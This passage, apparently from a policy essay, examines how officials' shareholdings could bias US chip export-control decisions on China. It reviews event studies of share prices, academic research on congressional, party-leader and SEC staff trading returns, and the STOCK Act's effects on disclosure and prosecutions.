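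The licence requirement for the H20 had a similar effect on Nvidia in April 2025 and a larger one on AMD, whose MI308 chip it also covered. Axios' *Trump chip export restrictions deal blow to Nvidia and AMD* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 6.9% and AMD's 7.4% on 16 April, after Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge and AMD of one of up to $800 million. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Asian suppliers also fell, by 2.5% at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes Nvidia's chips, and by 3.9% at the memory maker SK Hynix.

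The government had told Nvidia about the requirement on 9 April, a week before the shares fell. An official who knew this and sold $500,000 of shares in between would have avoided a $34,500 loss on 16 April alone.

Looser controls have had less consistent effects on share prices, so an official who holds chip shares can't count on a profit from every favourable decision. When Nvidia said in July 2025 that it would get H20 licences after all, its shares rose about 4% in a day and AMD's about 6%. But Nvidia's shares closed almost unchanged on 9 December 2025, the day after President Trump announced that it could sell the H200 to China. Investors may have expected the news, or doubted that China would let its companies buy many of the chips. Nvidia's later decision to stop shipping suggests such doubts were reasonable.

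Even a government review can move a chip company's share price. Nvidia was down 3.1% by early afternoon on 10 August 2026 as Washington examined Chinese companies' use of offshore data centres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Drops 3.1% to $217 as Washington Eyes China AI Chip Access* (2026). Knowing about a review could therefore be worth money months before officials write a rule.

Daily price moves can mislead, though. On 16 November 2026, when BIS issued the rule that followed, Nvidia fell 4.12% and AMD 5.58%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) shows why the rule can't explain all of those losses. The S&P 500 fell 1.92% that day, several other chipmakers fell more than 6%, and Nvidia was about to publish its first results since its chief executive resigned. Nvidia fell 2.2 percentage points more than the S&P 500, and even that difference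 could be due more to the sell-off in AI shares than to export controls.

### The New York Fed's event study

An event study deals with this problem by averaging over many announcements on different dates. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva collected the dates when BIS added Chinese companies and institutions to its lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied them. They had share prices for 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

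For each supplier, they measured how its shares normally moved with the market and with other common influences on returns, such as company size. They used the period from 150 to 50 days before the announcement so that the news could not distort this pattern. They then predicted the supplier's returns from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return.

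Suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than predicted in the 20 days after the announcement, mostly in the first few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied this by the number of suppliers to estimate a total loss of $130 billion. An official with $500,000 in an average affected supplier would have lost $12,500.

Share prices did not clearly fall before the announcements. The average abnormal return in the previous 10 days was −0.6%, which was within the margin of error of zero. This is some evidence against widespread trading on leaks, but a few officials could sell their shares without moving a large company's share price.

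The losses reflected damage to the businesses. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with similar exporters to China. They didn't replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

These results don't transfer directly to Nvidia. The study covered restrictions on particular customers, and on average only 9.4% of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese. A rule that closes the whole Chinese market to a company's product can do far more harm, as the 7% falls in 2022 and 2025 suggest.

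The losses may not last either. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up on American mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that export controls can hurt "even broadly diversified" funds. They also found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, and suggest that investors had finished selling or now demanded a higher return for the risk. An official who trades around the announcement could therefore profit from a decision that makes little difference to one who holds the shares for ten years.

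### Who gains from tighter controls

Depending on the holding, a conflict of interest could push an official towards allowing more chip sales to China or fewer. American cloud companies can benefit when chips stay in the United States. In late 2025 Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, while Nvidia lobbied against it.

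Owners of data centres can also gain. The November rule exempts many American-owned buyers from its new licence requirements, which gives an American company with a data centre in Malaysia an advantage over a local competitor. But a cloud company that rents chips to Chinese customers loses business under the same rule.

How a restriction affects rival chipmakers depends on how widely it applies. AMD fell with Nvidia in April 2025 because the government restricted both companies' chips. When the bad news concerns only Nvidia, AMD may benefit. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned, Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% that day and AMD's rose 5.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The resignation was not a policy decision, but an official who owns AMD shares could gain in a similar way by refusing a licence to Nvidia alone.

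Foreign companies may gain too. The New York Fed study found that non-American suppliers earned more revenue from China after the United States restricted their American competitors. For example, Chinese companies bought more chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, until the Netherlands introduced its own controls.

Many officials own shares in both chipmakers and cloud companies. Suppose one has $300,000 in Nvidia and $600,000 in a cloud company. If a refusal lowers Nvidia by 5% and raises the cloud company by 1%, the official loses $9,000 overall. If the cloud company rises by 3% instead, the official gains $3,000. In that second case, an ethics office that checked only for chipmaker shares would misjudge which way the official might lean.

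### Other explanations for a lenient decision

An official who owns Nvidia shares may approve chip sales to China for reasons unrelated to the shares. The government's July 2025 reversal on H20 chip sales to China had at least three other possible causes. Administration officials argued that exports would keep the world on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump a few days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets.

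Ideology is the easiest of these to check, because officials often wrote or spoke about China before they took office. If someone argued for exports long before buying any chip shares, the shares are unlikely to have caused that opinion. A person who believes that Nvidia will dominate AI also has a good reason to buy its shares, so finding that officials who own chip shares favour exports more than other officials do would not prove that owning the shares changed their minds.

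Lobbying can influence officials who own no shares in the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a fund-raising dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, in April 2025. Quartz reported that the proceeds went to MAGA Inc., a political group aligned with the President. Within days, the government imposed a licence requirement on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, so the dinner did not win immediate leniency. It may have helped Nvidia get a hearing later, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it did.

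Trade bargaining should produce concessions when the two governments are negotiating. The H20 reversal fits this pattern, but the remote-access rule does not fit well. Tang notes that BIS issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Perhaps the government wanted leverage, or was responding to pressure from Congress. Trade bargaining is hard to disprove as an explanation if it can account for both tighter and looser controls.

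The best evidence that a shareholding affected a decision would be officials approving one company's licence application and refusing a competitor's for a similar chip and buyer. A belief in free trade or a deal with China can explain why the government allows a class of chips, but can't easily explain that difference. Lobbying could also produce it, so the difference would be worth investigating but would not prove that the shareholding was responsible. BIS generally keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders can rarely make the comparison.

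### The government's own financial interest

The government itself makes money from some chip exports. If its 25% fee on H200 sales applied to all $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter, the government would receive $600 million.

That is less than the federal government spends in an hour, so the money alone is a poor reason to accept a serious security risk. It may still matter politically, because a President can present the fee as proof of a good deal. The fee also weakens any claim that a restriction is purely about security, since the government has shown that it will allow some sales for a price.

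The government owns shares as well. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel, an American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. Intel competes with Nvidia and AMD and wants to manufacture chips for other designers. If a decision raised Intel's share price by 5%, a stake worth $8.9 billion would gain $445 million.

Like the export fees, this gain would belong to the public. But the government's stake makes a private interest in Intel harder to detect, because an official who owns shares in the company can defend almost any favour to it as protecting the taxpayers' investment.

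## Studies of whether officials' trades beat the market

If officials profit from what they know, the shares they buy should do better than the market and those they sell should do worse. Economists have looked for this pattern since 2004, mostly among members of Congress, whose disclosure forms are public. They have found that the average member is a mediocre investor. The main exceptions are a small group of party leaders and, in the executive branch, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC staff's gains came from selling before bad news.

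### How the studies work

Researchers take the share and trade date from each form, then look up the share's return over a fixed period afterwards, often a year. To judge purchases and sales together, they usually build a hedged portfolio, an imaginary fund that buys whatever members buy and bets against whatever they sell. Suppose the shares members bought and the shares they sold both rose 15% over the next year, while the market rose 9%. The hedged portfolio earned nothing, even though the purchases beat the market by six percentage points, so the members showed no skill in choosing when to buy and when to sell.

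In a buy-and-hold study, researchers follow each trade separately and subtract the benchmark's return from the share's. This is close to what an investor experiences, but it can exaggerate an effect. A share can gain more than 100% but can't lose more than that, so a few big winners can raise the average. And if ten members buy Nvidia in the same month and its price doubles, a simple count would include ten successes that all came from one event.

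In a calendar-time study, researchers put all the recent trades into one portfolio and record its return month by month. The ten Nvidia purchases then affect the same few months' results. Six years of data give only 72 monthly observations, however many trades members made, so this method is more cautious and can miss real effects. Researchers then fit an equation such as the Fama-French three-factor model:

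**portfolio return − safe return = α + b × (market return − safe return) + s × SMB + h × HML + error**

SMB is the amount by which small companies' shares beat large ones' that month. HML is the amount by which shares that are cheap relative to book value beat expensive ones. The numbers b, s and h describe what kind of shares the portfolio holds, and alpha (α) is the average monthly abnormal return that remains.

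Whether an official's trades beat the market can depend on the benchmark. Manuel (2026), in *Nancy Pelosi's Stock Trading Record*, calculated that $1 in the shares disclosed by Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, would have grown to $6.21 between 2016 and 2026, compared with $4.25 in the S&P 500 and $6.28 in the Nasdaq-100, an index heavy in technology companies. The close match with the Nasdaq-100 suggests that the gains came from a decision to own technology shares. Nvidia has risen so much that almost any long-term shareholder would look well informed against a broad index, which makes such an index a poor benchmark for officials who own chip shares. Pelosi's office has said that her husband makes the trades and that she is not involved.

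Disclosure forms give trade values only as ranges, which adds another source of error. Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, valued each trade at the middle of its range, and every trade above $250,000 at $250,000. Roodman, Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning*, use the bottom of the range. A trade reported as $1,001 to $15,000 counts as about $8,000 under the first method and $1,001 under the second. The 2004 paper's cap may matter more, because a $5 million trade made ahead of a policy decision counts for a twentieth of its actual value. Researchers can avoid these estimates by counting every trade equally, but then a $2,000 purchase counts as much as a $5 million one.

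Counting trades equally also gives the most weight to the officials who report the most trades. Georgetown University students found that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, disclosed 4,787 transactions between January 2025 and October 2026 (Skinner, 2026, *Khanna, Armstrong, McCaul*). That was nearly 55% of all trades reported by House Democrats, so a study that counted each of those trades equally would mostly measure the accounts on his forms. Khanna says he does not trade shares himself and has no control over the investments.

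Ziobrowski and colleagues could not use some forms because they could not decipher the handwriting and abbreviations. The missing trades may not be a random sample. *Unreadable Political Trades* reports that people connected through unreadable filings are more likely to co-sponsor a bill soon afterwards. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* examines whether members put their best-informed trades on paper forms, which are harder to process than electronic ones. If they do, researchers who rely on easily processed data will miss those trades.

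### Senators in the 1990s

Ziobrowski and colleagues collected about 6,000 trades that senators, their spouses and their dependent children made from 1993 to 1998. Weighted by value, the shares they bought beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month over the following year, and the shares they sold lagged it by 0.12. The difference is about 12 percentage points a year, roughly twice what earlier researchers had found for company insiders trading their own firms' shares. The result received wide press coverage and helped build support for the STOCK Act.

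The 12% figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Four senators (Claiborne Pell, John Warner, John Danforth and Barbara Boxer) made nearly half of the trades. The table gives the hedged portfolio's abnormal return under the Fama-French model, with monthly figures multiplied by 12. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

| How the trades count | Abnormal return per year | Statistically significant |
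|---|---|---|
| All trades together, by value | 12.5% | Yes |
| All trades together, equally | 4.0% | No |
| Each senator equally, their trades by value | 4.6% | No |
| Each senator equally, their trades equally | 3.3% | No |

Ziobrowski and colleagues concluded that an information advantage was common in the Senate, because the shares senators bought still beat the market when every senator counted equally. Eggers and Hainmueller (2013) countered in *Capitol Losses* that a few well-informed or lucky senators could explain the 12%, and that the average senator showed no clear advantage. The hedged figures support this second view, although six years of data is too little to distinguish a real advantage of 3% or 4% a year from luck.

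Senators with less than seven years in office did best, while those with more than 16 years showed no significant advantage on the hedged measure. This is also hard to explain if power brings profitable information, because the longest-serving senators tend to have the most power.

In a later study, Ziobrowski's team reported that House members' purchases between 1985 and 2001 beat the market by about 6% a year. Eggers and Hainmueller pointed out that the shares these members sold later did just as well. They also wrote that the team had refused to share its data with other researchers, so anyone who wanted to check either study had to transcribe thousands of forms.

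### Congress since 2004

Eggers and Hainmueller applied the same method to 48,309 trades from 2004 to 2008. The hedged returns were close to zero, and none was significantly positive.

Eggers and Hainmueller also reconstructed what 422 members owned by working backwards through their trades from each year-end list of holdings. Members often keep shares for years, so a hypothetical one-year portfolio can be a poor guide to what they earn. An investment of $100 in the average member's portfolio at the start of 2004 would have fallen to $69 by the end of 2008, compared with $80 in a fund that tracked the whole market. After adjusting for the kinds of shares members held, Eggers and Hainmueller estimated that members' portfolios lagged the market by 2.8% a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.5% to 4.9%. Republicans, Democrats and members of powerful committees all lagged.

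Ordinary investors who pick their own shares also tend to lag the market, so members' poor returns need no special explanation. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that most members avoided trading on what they knew because the money wasn't worth the risk of scandal, prosecution or losing an election.

Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2020), in *Relief Rally*, studied senators from 2012 to March 2020 and found no sign that they were better at picking shares in industries their committees oversaw. But the shares that senators sold after a briefing on COVID-19 on 24 January 2020 later trailed the market by 9%. The shares they bought in that period also trailed it, by 3%, which would be odd if they had clearly foreseen the crash. The Justice Department investigated several senators over their sales and charged none of them.

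The team then extended its analysis to the House. Bruce Sacerdote, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Woods and Wong (2024) that members "do average" on their trades from 2012 to late 2020. He was more cautious about individuals, saying, "You cannot rule out that there's some serious insider trading going on" (Dartmouth College, *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes*, 2022).

*Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) has the longest record since the STOCK Act, covering every member of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, their portfolios matched the market at best. Most members seem to follow the same public signals as everyone else. They tended to own what financial professionals recommended, and they traded in line with the mood of small investors, as estimated from social media posts. Their trades did not predict later price changes.

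Averaging purchases and sales can still hide skill in one of them. Sherwood News describes research in which members' bets on falling prices made money, while their bets on rising prices did not do much better than average. The difference is plausible because members often hear early about investigations and new restrictions. New chip restrictions have also moved Nvidia's share price more reliably than looser rules have.

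### Party leaders

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, looked separately at the people who control what Congress does. They used trades from 1995 to 2021 and counted as leaders the Speaker of the House, the parties' floor leaders, the whips who organise votes, and the chairs of each party's members. According to Dinerstein, in *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, 47 people held these posts, but only 20 of them traded shares both before and after their promotion. Wei and Zhou matched each of the 20 to an ordinary member of similar age and length of service, and of the same party, chamber and sex. They then compared how the two groups' results changed:

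**leadership effect = (leaders after − leaders before) − (peers after − peers before)**

Before promotion, future leaders and their peers both did worse than simple benchmarks. Afterwards, the leaders' trades beat their peers' by 47 percentage points a year on the buy-and-hold measure. Dinerstein reports that, over six months, promotion raised returns by up to 29% on purchases and 24.5% on sales. The leaders had been poor investors before promotion, so the difference did not arise simply because good investors were more likely to become leaders.

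Wei and Zhou think that some of the gain came from power over government. They report in their summary, *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, that leaders earned much more when their party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House made less difference. A majority leader can decide whether and when a bill gets a vote, so any advantage from controlling the legislative agenda should appear when the leader's party holds the chamber. When leaders sold a company's stock, that company was more likely to face a hearing, an investigation or regulatory action in the following months. Ma (2025) notes in *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades* that leaders' purchases did not predict such events.

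Companies whose shares leaders bought also received more federal contracts over the next one to two years, and a larger proportion of those contracts were awarded without competition. The leader's party became more likely to vote for bills that would help the company and against bills that would hurt it. This voting pattern was weaker after sales, so leaders seemed more eager to help companies they owned shares in than to harm companies whose shares they had sold. If the purchases caused these changes, they matter more than the trading profits, because the public gets worse laws and may overpay for government contracts. Wei and Zhou, quoted by Ma, write that leaders may "shape policy outcomes to enrich themselves".

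The other source of gains may be contact with companies. Leaders did especially well on shares in companies that gave to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states. They tended to buy before good news and sell before bad news, but only when executives would have known the news in advance, as with a change in the dividend. Their trades did not anticipate lawsuits or competitors' setbacks. A skilled investor might have anticipated some news of both kinds, so the difference suggests that executives gave leaders tips. Eggers and Hainmueller had already found that members' investments in local companies tended to do better than their other investments, but they found no such advantage for investments in campaign contributors.

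### How strong is the leadership result?

Twenty people is a small sample, so one of them can dominate the result. Eggers and Hainmueller found that House leaders lagged the market by about 6% a year from 2004 to 2008, mostly because Steny Hoyer, a senior Democrat, owned only one stock, Telkonet, which lost nearly all its value. An equally extreme winner could make leaders appear to have an advantage. Pelosi is an obvious candidate, because she was in the leadership from 2002 until after the data end, and her household owned technology shares during a long boom. The 47-point estimate is credible only if it holds up when researchers leave out each leader in turn.

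The gap is also hard to believe as a measure of how fast anyone's wealth grew. An extra 47% a year would double an otherwise flat portfolio in less than two years. But the figure describes trades, and a leader may keep most of their money in assets they rarely trade. A few big winners can also inflate buy-and-hold averages. Wei and Zhou ran calendar-time tests too, and found that leaders' alpha still rose after promotion while their peers' stayed flat. That result makes it more credible that leaders' returns improved, but it is weaker support for the 47-point figure.

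Eggers and Hainmueller's finding that leaders' investments did badly does not directly contradict this result. Their study counted committee chairs and ranking minority members as leaders, covered only five years, and measured returns on everything leaders owned rather than on their recent trades.

The contracts and votes could have innocent explanations. A growing company is likely to win more contracts and attract investors. A Democratic leader might buy solar shares because the party already supports solar power, and the party would vote for solar bills anyway. These explanations account less well for the link with control of the chamber, since a leader does not become a better judge of companies when their party wins an election. Wei and Zhou do not claim to prove that any leader broke the law, and they accept that advance knowledge of legislation could alone give leaders an edge, without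 tips from companies.

Members of Congress can have poor returns on average even if their leaders beat the market by a wide margin. Suppose 400 members own shares, and 395 of them trail the market by 1% a year while five leaders beat it by 47%. The average member then trails the market by 0.4%. Chen and Sacerdote could therefore be right that Congress as a whole trades like the general public, even if the few leaders who decide whether a chip bill reaches a vote earn much higher returns.

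### Regulators and central bankers

Researchers know much less about the trades of executive branch officials, who decide chip licences. *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (Rajgopal and White, 2015) provides the best evidence. It uses 7,197 anonymised trades by SEC staff from late 2009 to 2011, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. A hedged portfolio of the staff's trades in American shares returned about 8.5% a year more than a pricing model predicted, and nearly all of that excess came from sales. The shares that staff bought beat the model's prediction by only 0.56% over the next year, while the shares they sold fell short of it by 7.97%.

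Rajgopal and White could not rule out luck, but they doubted that skill explained the returns, because skilled investors should do well on purchases too. They also found that SEC staff were unusually likely to sell shares shortly before 12 enforcement actions and in the 90 days after 11 whistle-blower complaints. These events show how staff could have used private information, but they account for too few of the trades to explain the whole 8.5%.

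The SEC replied that its ethics office had approved every trade in advance and that its policy had required most of the sales. Staff had to sell their shares in a company when they were assigned to investigate it. Rajgopal and White answered that the policy was bad even if every employee obeyed it, because the investigations are secret and staff sell before other investors learn of them. They also questioned whether the policy could explain so many well-timed sales.

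BIS could face the same problem. An official who has to sell Nvidia shares before joining a confidential investigation of the company obeys the conflict rule but also passes any later loss on to the buyer. Officials can avoid most of this problem by selling when they are appointed, before any particular case comes up, or by recusing themselves without selling.

The best-known evidence about Federal Reserve officials comes from individual cases, which can't show whether officials as a group beat the market. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, made share trades worth more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was supporting financial markets through the pandemic. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, traded shares in real estate investment trusts the same year. Both said they had followed the Fed's ethics rules, and both left office in autumn 2021. The Fed's inspector general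 later found that neither had broken the trading rules, but criticised how their trades looked. In 2022 the Fed barred senior officials from buying individual shares.

A 2022 Wall Street Journal review examined officials' stock ownership instead of their returns. It covered the disclosure forms of about 12,000 senior executive branch officials for 2016 to 2021. More than 2,600 of them, about one in five, reported shares in companies that were lobbying their agencies. More than 60 officials at five agencies traded a company's shares shortly before their agency announced enforcement action against it. Many of these officials may have had no involvement in the matter, since a large agency deals with thousands of companies. The review is better evidence of how often conflicts could arise than of how often they changed a decision.

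### Why poor returns don't prove that decisions were unbiased

An official can favour a company and still earn poor returns overall. Suppose an official has $1 million in the shares of 20 companies, including $50,000 in Nvidia, and approves a licence partly to help Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price rises 5%, the official gains $2,500, or 0.25% of the portfolio. The other 19 holdings could easily lose more than that. Eggers and Hainmueller's margin of error was more than four percentage points wide, so they could not have detected a gain of this size even if every member of Congress had made one.

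Studies of trades also miss officials who keep their shares for years, because they make no trades to examine. High returns don't prove bias, since an official can profit from advance knowledge of a rule without having influenced it.

These methods work only for assets with a regular market price. Ziobrowski and colleagues excluded foreign shares, newly listed companies and anything in a blind trust, and Eggers and Hainmueller studied only shares listed on American exchanges. Neither study would include a stake in a private AI company, or in a family business with a foreign state investor, even if a decision on chip policy greatly increased its value.

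## What the STOCK Act changed

Senators traded far less after the STOCK Act of 2012, and some evidence suggests that members' trades became less profitable and less informative. It is much harder to show that the law caused these changes. Members have reported about one in eight trades late, and no member is known to have been convicted of trading on information from Congress.

### Comparing trades before and after the law

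Economists treat the Act as a natural experiment, comparing the behaviour of members of Congress before and after it became law. If members used to profit from confidential information and the law deterred them, their returns should have fallen after April 2012. The law should not have changed their skill at interpreting public news, so a fall would suggest that the earlier gains came from confidential information.

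The Act's effect is hard to isolate because much else changed at about the same time. The market crashed in 2008, before the Act, and share prices rose for most of the years after it. Elections replaced some members, and the records changed too. Karadas, Schlosky and Hall (2021), in *Did Politicians Use Non-Public Macroeconomic Information in Their Stock Trades?*, explain that members used to report a whole year's trades on paper the following May, so a trade could go undisclosed for up to 17 months. The Act cut that to 45 days.

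Publicity may also explain why some members of Congress stopped trading stocks. In November 2011 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on insider trading in Congress. Within days, the House bill went from nine co-sponsors to 131, according to *The Impact of the STOCK Act on Stock Trading Activity*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Members who stopped trading that winter may have been more afraid of reporters than of a law not yet passed. Because the Act then covered every member on the same day, researchers have no unaffected group in Congress for comparison.

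### Less trading in the Senate

Public Citizen found that the total value of senators' trades was 66% lower in the three years after the Act than in the three years before. The number of trades fell by 68% between 2009 and 2015. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the upper estimate of the trades' value at $1.5 billion in 2010 and $337 million in 2015, a fall of 77%. Trading spiked in 2010, so starting the comparison there exaggerates the decline.

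The departure of a few senators could account for much of the fall in Senate trading. Politico later found that a small group of very wealthy lawmakers made two-thirds of all trades in Congress. If two or three such senators leave, the total can collapse even if everyone else trades as before. John Kerry, one of the richest senators, left in early 2013. Researchers would need to follow the same senators across 2012 to separate the effect of departures from changes in behaviour.

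Even if the law caused the whole decline, senators who stopped trading may have kept their shares, and with them the conflict of interest.

### Returns and information

In *Trading on Private Information*, Karadas (2019) found the largest gains among powerful Republicans. Between 2004 and 2010, a hedged portfolio based on their trades, with each position held for a week, earned an abnormal return of more than 35% a year, or about 0.6% a week. After the Act, the abnormal returns disappeared.

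The law may have stopped these members from using what they knew. But a group singled out for having the highest returns in one period will usually do worse in the next, with or without a new law. Eggers and Hainmueller found no advantage for the average member between 2004 and 2008, so the Act had little advantage to remove for most of Congress. Chen and Sacerdote found that members at best match the market, but their data begin in 2012, so they can't show whether the Act made a difference.

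Karadas and colleagues looked for a different kind of information: whether members as a group knew where the economy was heading. For each company, they counted the members who had bought and sold its shares over three months and calculated:

**trading index = (buyers − sellers) ÷ (buyers + sellers)**

They then averaged the index across all companies. News about one company, such as an export licence for Nvidia, mostly cancels out in the average, which leaves members' view of the market as a whole. They tested whether the index predicted the next month's market return, after allowing for interest rates, past returns and similar influences.

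Before the Act, when the index rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), the market's return the next month was 1.73 percentage points higher. When the researchers added trades from April 2012 to the end of 2014, the figure dropped to 0.92 points. They concluded that members had used confidential economic information and that the Act had curbed the practice.

The size of the drop is puzzling. The added months make up only a quarter of the full period, so if members' trades had just stopped predicting the market, the figure should have fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 1.3. It fell by almost half, so the later trades probably pointed in the wrong direction, as they would if members kept selling while the market kept rising. Deterrence explains why members would lose an advantage, but not why they would start getting the market wrong. Karadas and colleagues did not analyse the later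 months separately because there were too few of them.

### Why Congress withdrew online posting

The original Act would have put the financial reports of members of Congress, senior congressional staff and about 28,000 senior executive branch officials in an online database that anyone could search, sort and download. Groups representing federal employees sued. Congress postponed the plan and ordered an independent review.

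In *The STOCK Act* (2013), the National Academy of Public Administration recommended suspending the plan indefinitely. It argued that a searchable database would give criminals and foreign intelligence services verified details of officials' wealth, debts and families. The Defense Department told the Academy that about 30% of its officials who file public reports worked in intelligence positions. The State Department feared for staff in countries where people would consider an ordinary American salary a fortune. Science agencies said candidates had turned down jobs because of the rule.

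The panel also expected little benefit. An agency ethics officer knows what each official works on and can compare that with the official's investments, but an outsider with a copy of the form usually can't.

This is a strong case for protecting an intelligence officer abroad, although the National Academy of Public Administration panel admitted to a "dearth of quantitative data" on harm from existing disclosure and relied mostly on testimony. The case is weak for members of Congress, because the panel itself found that their reports serve mainly to let voters, reporters and opponents judge them, and those are the people who most need a searchable database. The panel still opposed one for any filer, including legislators.

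The Senate passed the amendment on 11 April 2013 without debate, the House followed the next day, and President Obama signed it on 15 April. Public Citizen argues that Congress could have exempted only the officials with real safety concerns. Instead, the amendment kept the online posting requirement for only about 70 executive branch officials and removed it for congressional staff. Reports by members of Congress stayed online, but Congress dropped the searchable database and let members keep filing on paper.

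The requirement to post reports online still covers the Commerce Secretary, but the under secretary who runs BIS ranks too low to be covered, so anyone who wants to see that official's trades has to request the reports.

### Share prices around the amendment

*The Amendment of the Stock Act and the Prices of Stocks* (Blau, Whitby and Wilson, 2018) measured abnormal returns over the three days around the amendment's signing for the 50 shares that the most members of Congress owned. These returns averaged 0.81% for the 50 shares most widely owned by members at the end of 2012, and 0.92% for the list a year later. The researchers inferred that investors expected people close to Congress to profit more easily from what they knew.

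The evidence for that inference is weak. The gain was statistically significant only against an index that gives small and large companies equal weight. Members mostly own stock in large companies, so the result may partly reflect large companies outperforming small ones that week. Against an index weighted by company size, the three-day gain was not reliably different from zero.

The Boston Marathon bombing also happened on the day of the signing. Blau and colleagues reply that most of the gain came earlier, with a rise of about 2% over the previous ten days, or 0.9% against the size-weighted index. But nobody introduced the amendment until late on 11 April, two trading days before the signing, so investors had no bill to react to for most of those ten days. The amendment also left insider-trading law and members' own reporting deadlines unchanged. Moving staff members' reports offline seems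 unlikely to add almost 1% to the value of America's best-known companies.

### Late reports around elections

Members who thought their trades looked bad might try to keep them out of the news before an election. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, by three Boston College researchers, tests this with about 93,000 trades reported between 2013 and 2023. It compares the trades members reported from a month before their primary until the November election with those reported at other times.

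In the 45 days after they were made, trades reported in the election period earned 0.27 percentage points less than others. The gap was about half a percentage point for members in close races, with no clear gap for members in safe seats or for retiring members, who had no voters to worry about.

The researchers also looked at trades that the law required members to report before election day. Members were 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to miss the deadline and report after the vote in an election year than at the same time in other years. In the paper's main example, a House member sold Boeing shares weeks before his committee published a highly critical report on the company. He disclosed the sale late, after winning re-election by 333 votes, though the dates alone do not show why.

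These results are consistent with members deliberately delaying their reports, but the sums are small. Trades reported outside the election period earned ordinary returns on average. The gap between the two groups arose because trades reported during the campaign did badly, so members who held reports back were not, as a group, hiding large profits.

### Paper forms and "suspicious" filers

*Unreadable Political Trades* examines 5,113 reports by House members. Fewer than a third were scans of paper forms, but those contained about two-thirds of the transactions. Over the next one to two months, purchases in the scanned reports earned 0.33 to 0.41 percentage points more than purchases in electronic ones. They were also more likely to come from the account of a spouse or child.

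Convenience may explain some of this. If a broker makes hundreds of trades for a member's family, the office may find it easier to scan the printed list than to type it in. That would explain why scans contain more trades and more family accounts, but not why the purchases did better.

The Boston College researchers found a weaker pattern in both chambers. Over the full period, trades reported on paper did no better than those reported electronically. A gap of 0.15 to 0.25 points appeared only when the researchers excluded the early years, when many members had not yet switched to electronic filing. In 24 cases, a member went back to paper. Members reported 58% of the trades in these cases after the deadline, but the trades earned no abnormal return.

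The researchers labelled members "suspicious" if they filed trade reports late unusually often or still filed on paper in 2017 or later. Over 45 days, these members' trades earned 0.3 percentage points more than their colleagues', which is $45 on a $15,000 purchase and $1,500 on a $500,000 one. This small average difference could hide a few very profitable trades among thousands of ordinary ones, or it could reflect different investing styles. The label is a reasonable way to choose whose reports to audit, but it is not evidence against any one person.

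### Compliance and prosecutions

*Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* found that members reported 13% of the trades in its sample after the deadline between 2013 and 2023, or about 12,000 trades. The ethics committees often waive the $200 late fee. Neither chamber publishes a full list of the fees it charges or waives, so outsiders can't calculate how often members pay.

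Reporting trades late is a much lesser offence than insider trading, but headlines describe both by saying that a member "violated the STOCK Act". Semafor reported in July 2026 that such headlines have fed public distrust even without evidence of misuse. Tom Malinowski, a New Jersey Democrat, lost his House seat in 2022 after Republicans attacked him over late reports. His successor, the Republican Tom Kean Jr., has since faced criticism because his office reported trades made while he was away for medical treatment. Malinowski defended him, saying that most members do not direct their own trades.

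Stock sales before the pandemic crash were the most serious test of the insider-trading rules. On 13 February 2020 Senator Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between about $630,000 and $1.7 million. He said he had relied only on public news. A finance researcher quoted in Tulane University's *Researcher says senator’s trades could be first test of STOCK Act* called the sales "exactly the kind of behavior the law was written to stop", but thought a link to confidential information could be hard to prove.

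The Justice Department ended its investigation of Burr in January 2021 without charges, and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed its own two years later without taking action. Prosecutors had already dropped inquiries into Senators Kelly Loeffler, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, who all said that other people had made the trades.

Karadas and colleagues noted that, as of mid-2021, no court had found a politician guilty of violating the Act. No such conviction has become public since. The closest case is Chris Collins, a New York Republican. As a board member of a biotechnology company, he learned that its drug trial had failed and told his son. The son and others sold their shares, avoiding more than $768,000 in losses. Collins pleaded guilty and received a sentence of just over two years in prison, but President Trump later pardoned him. His information came from the company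 rather than from Congress, however, and older law was enough to convict him.

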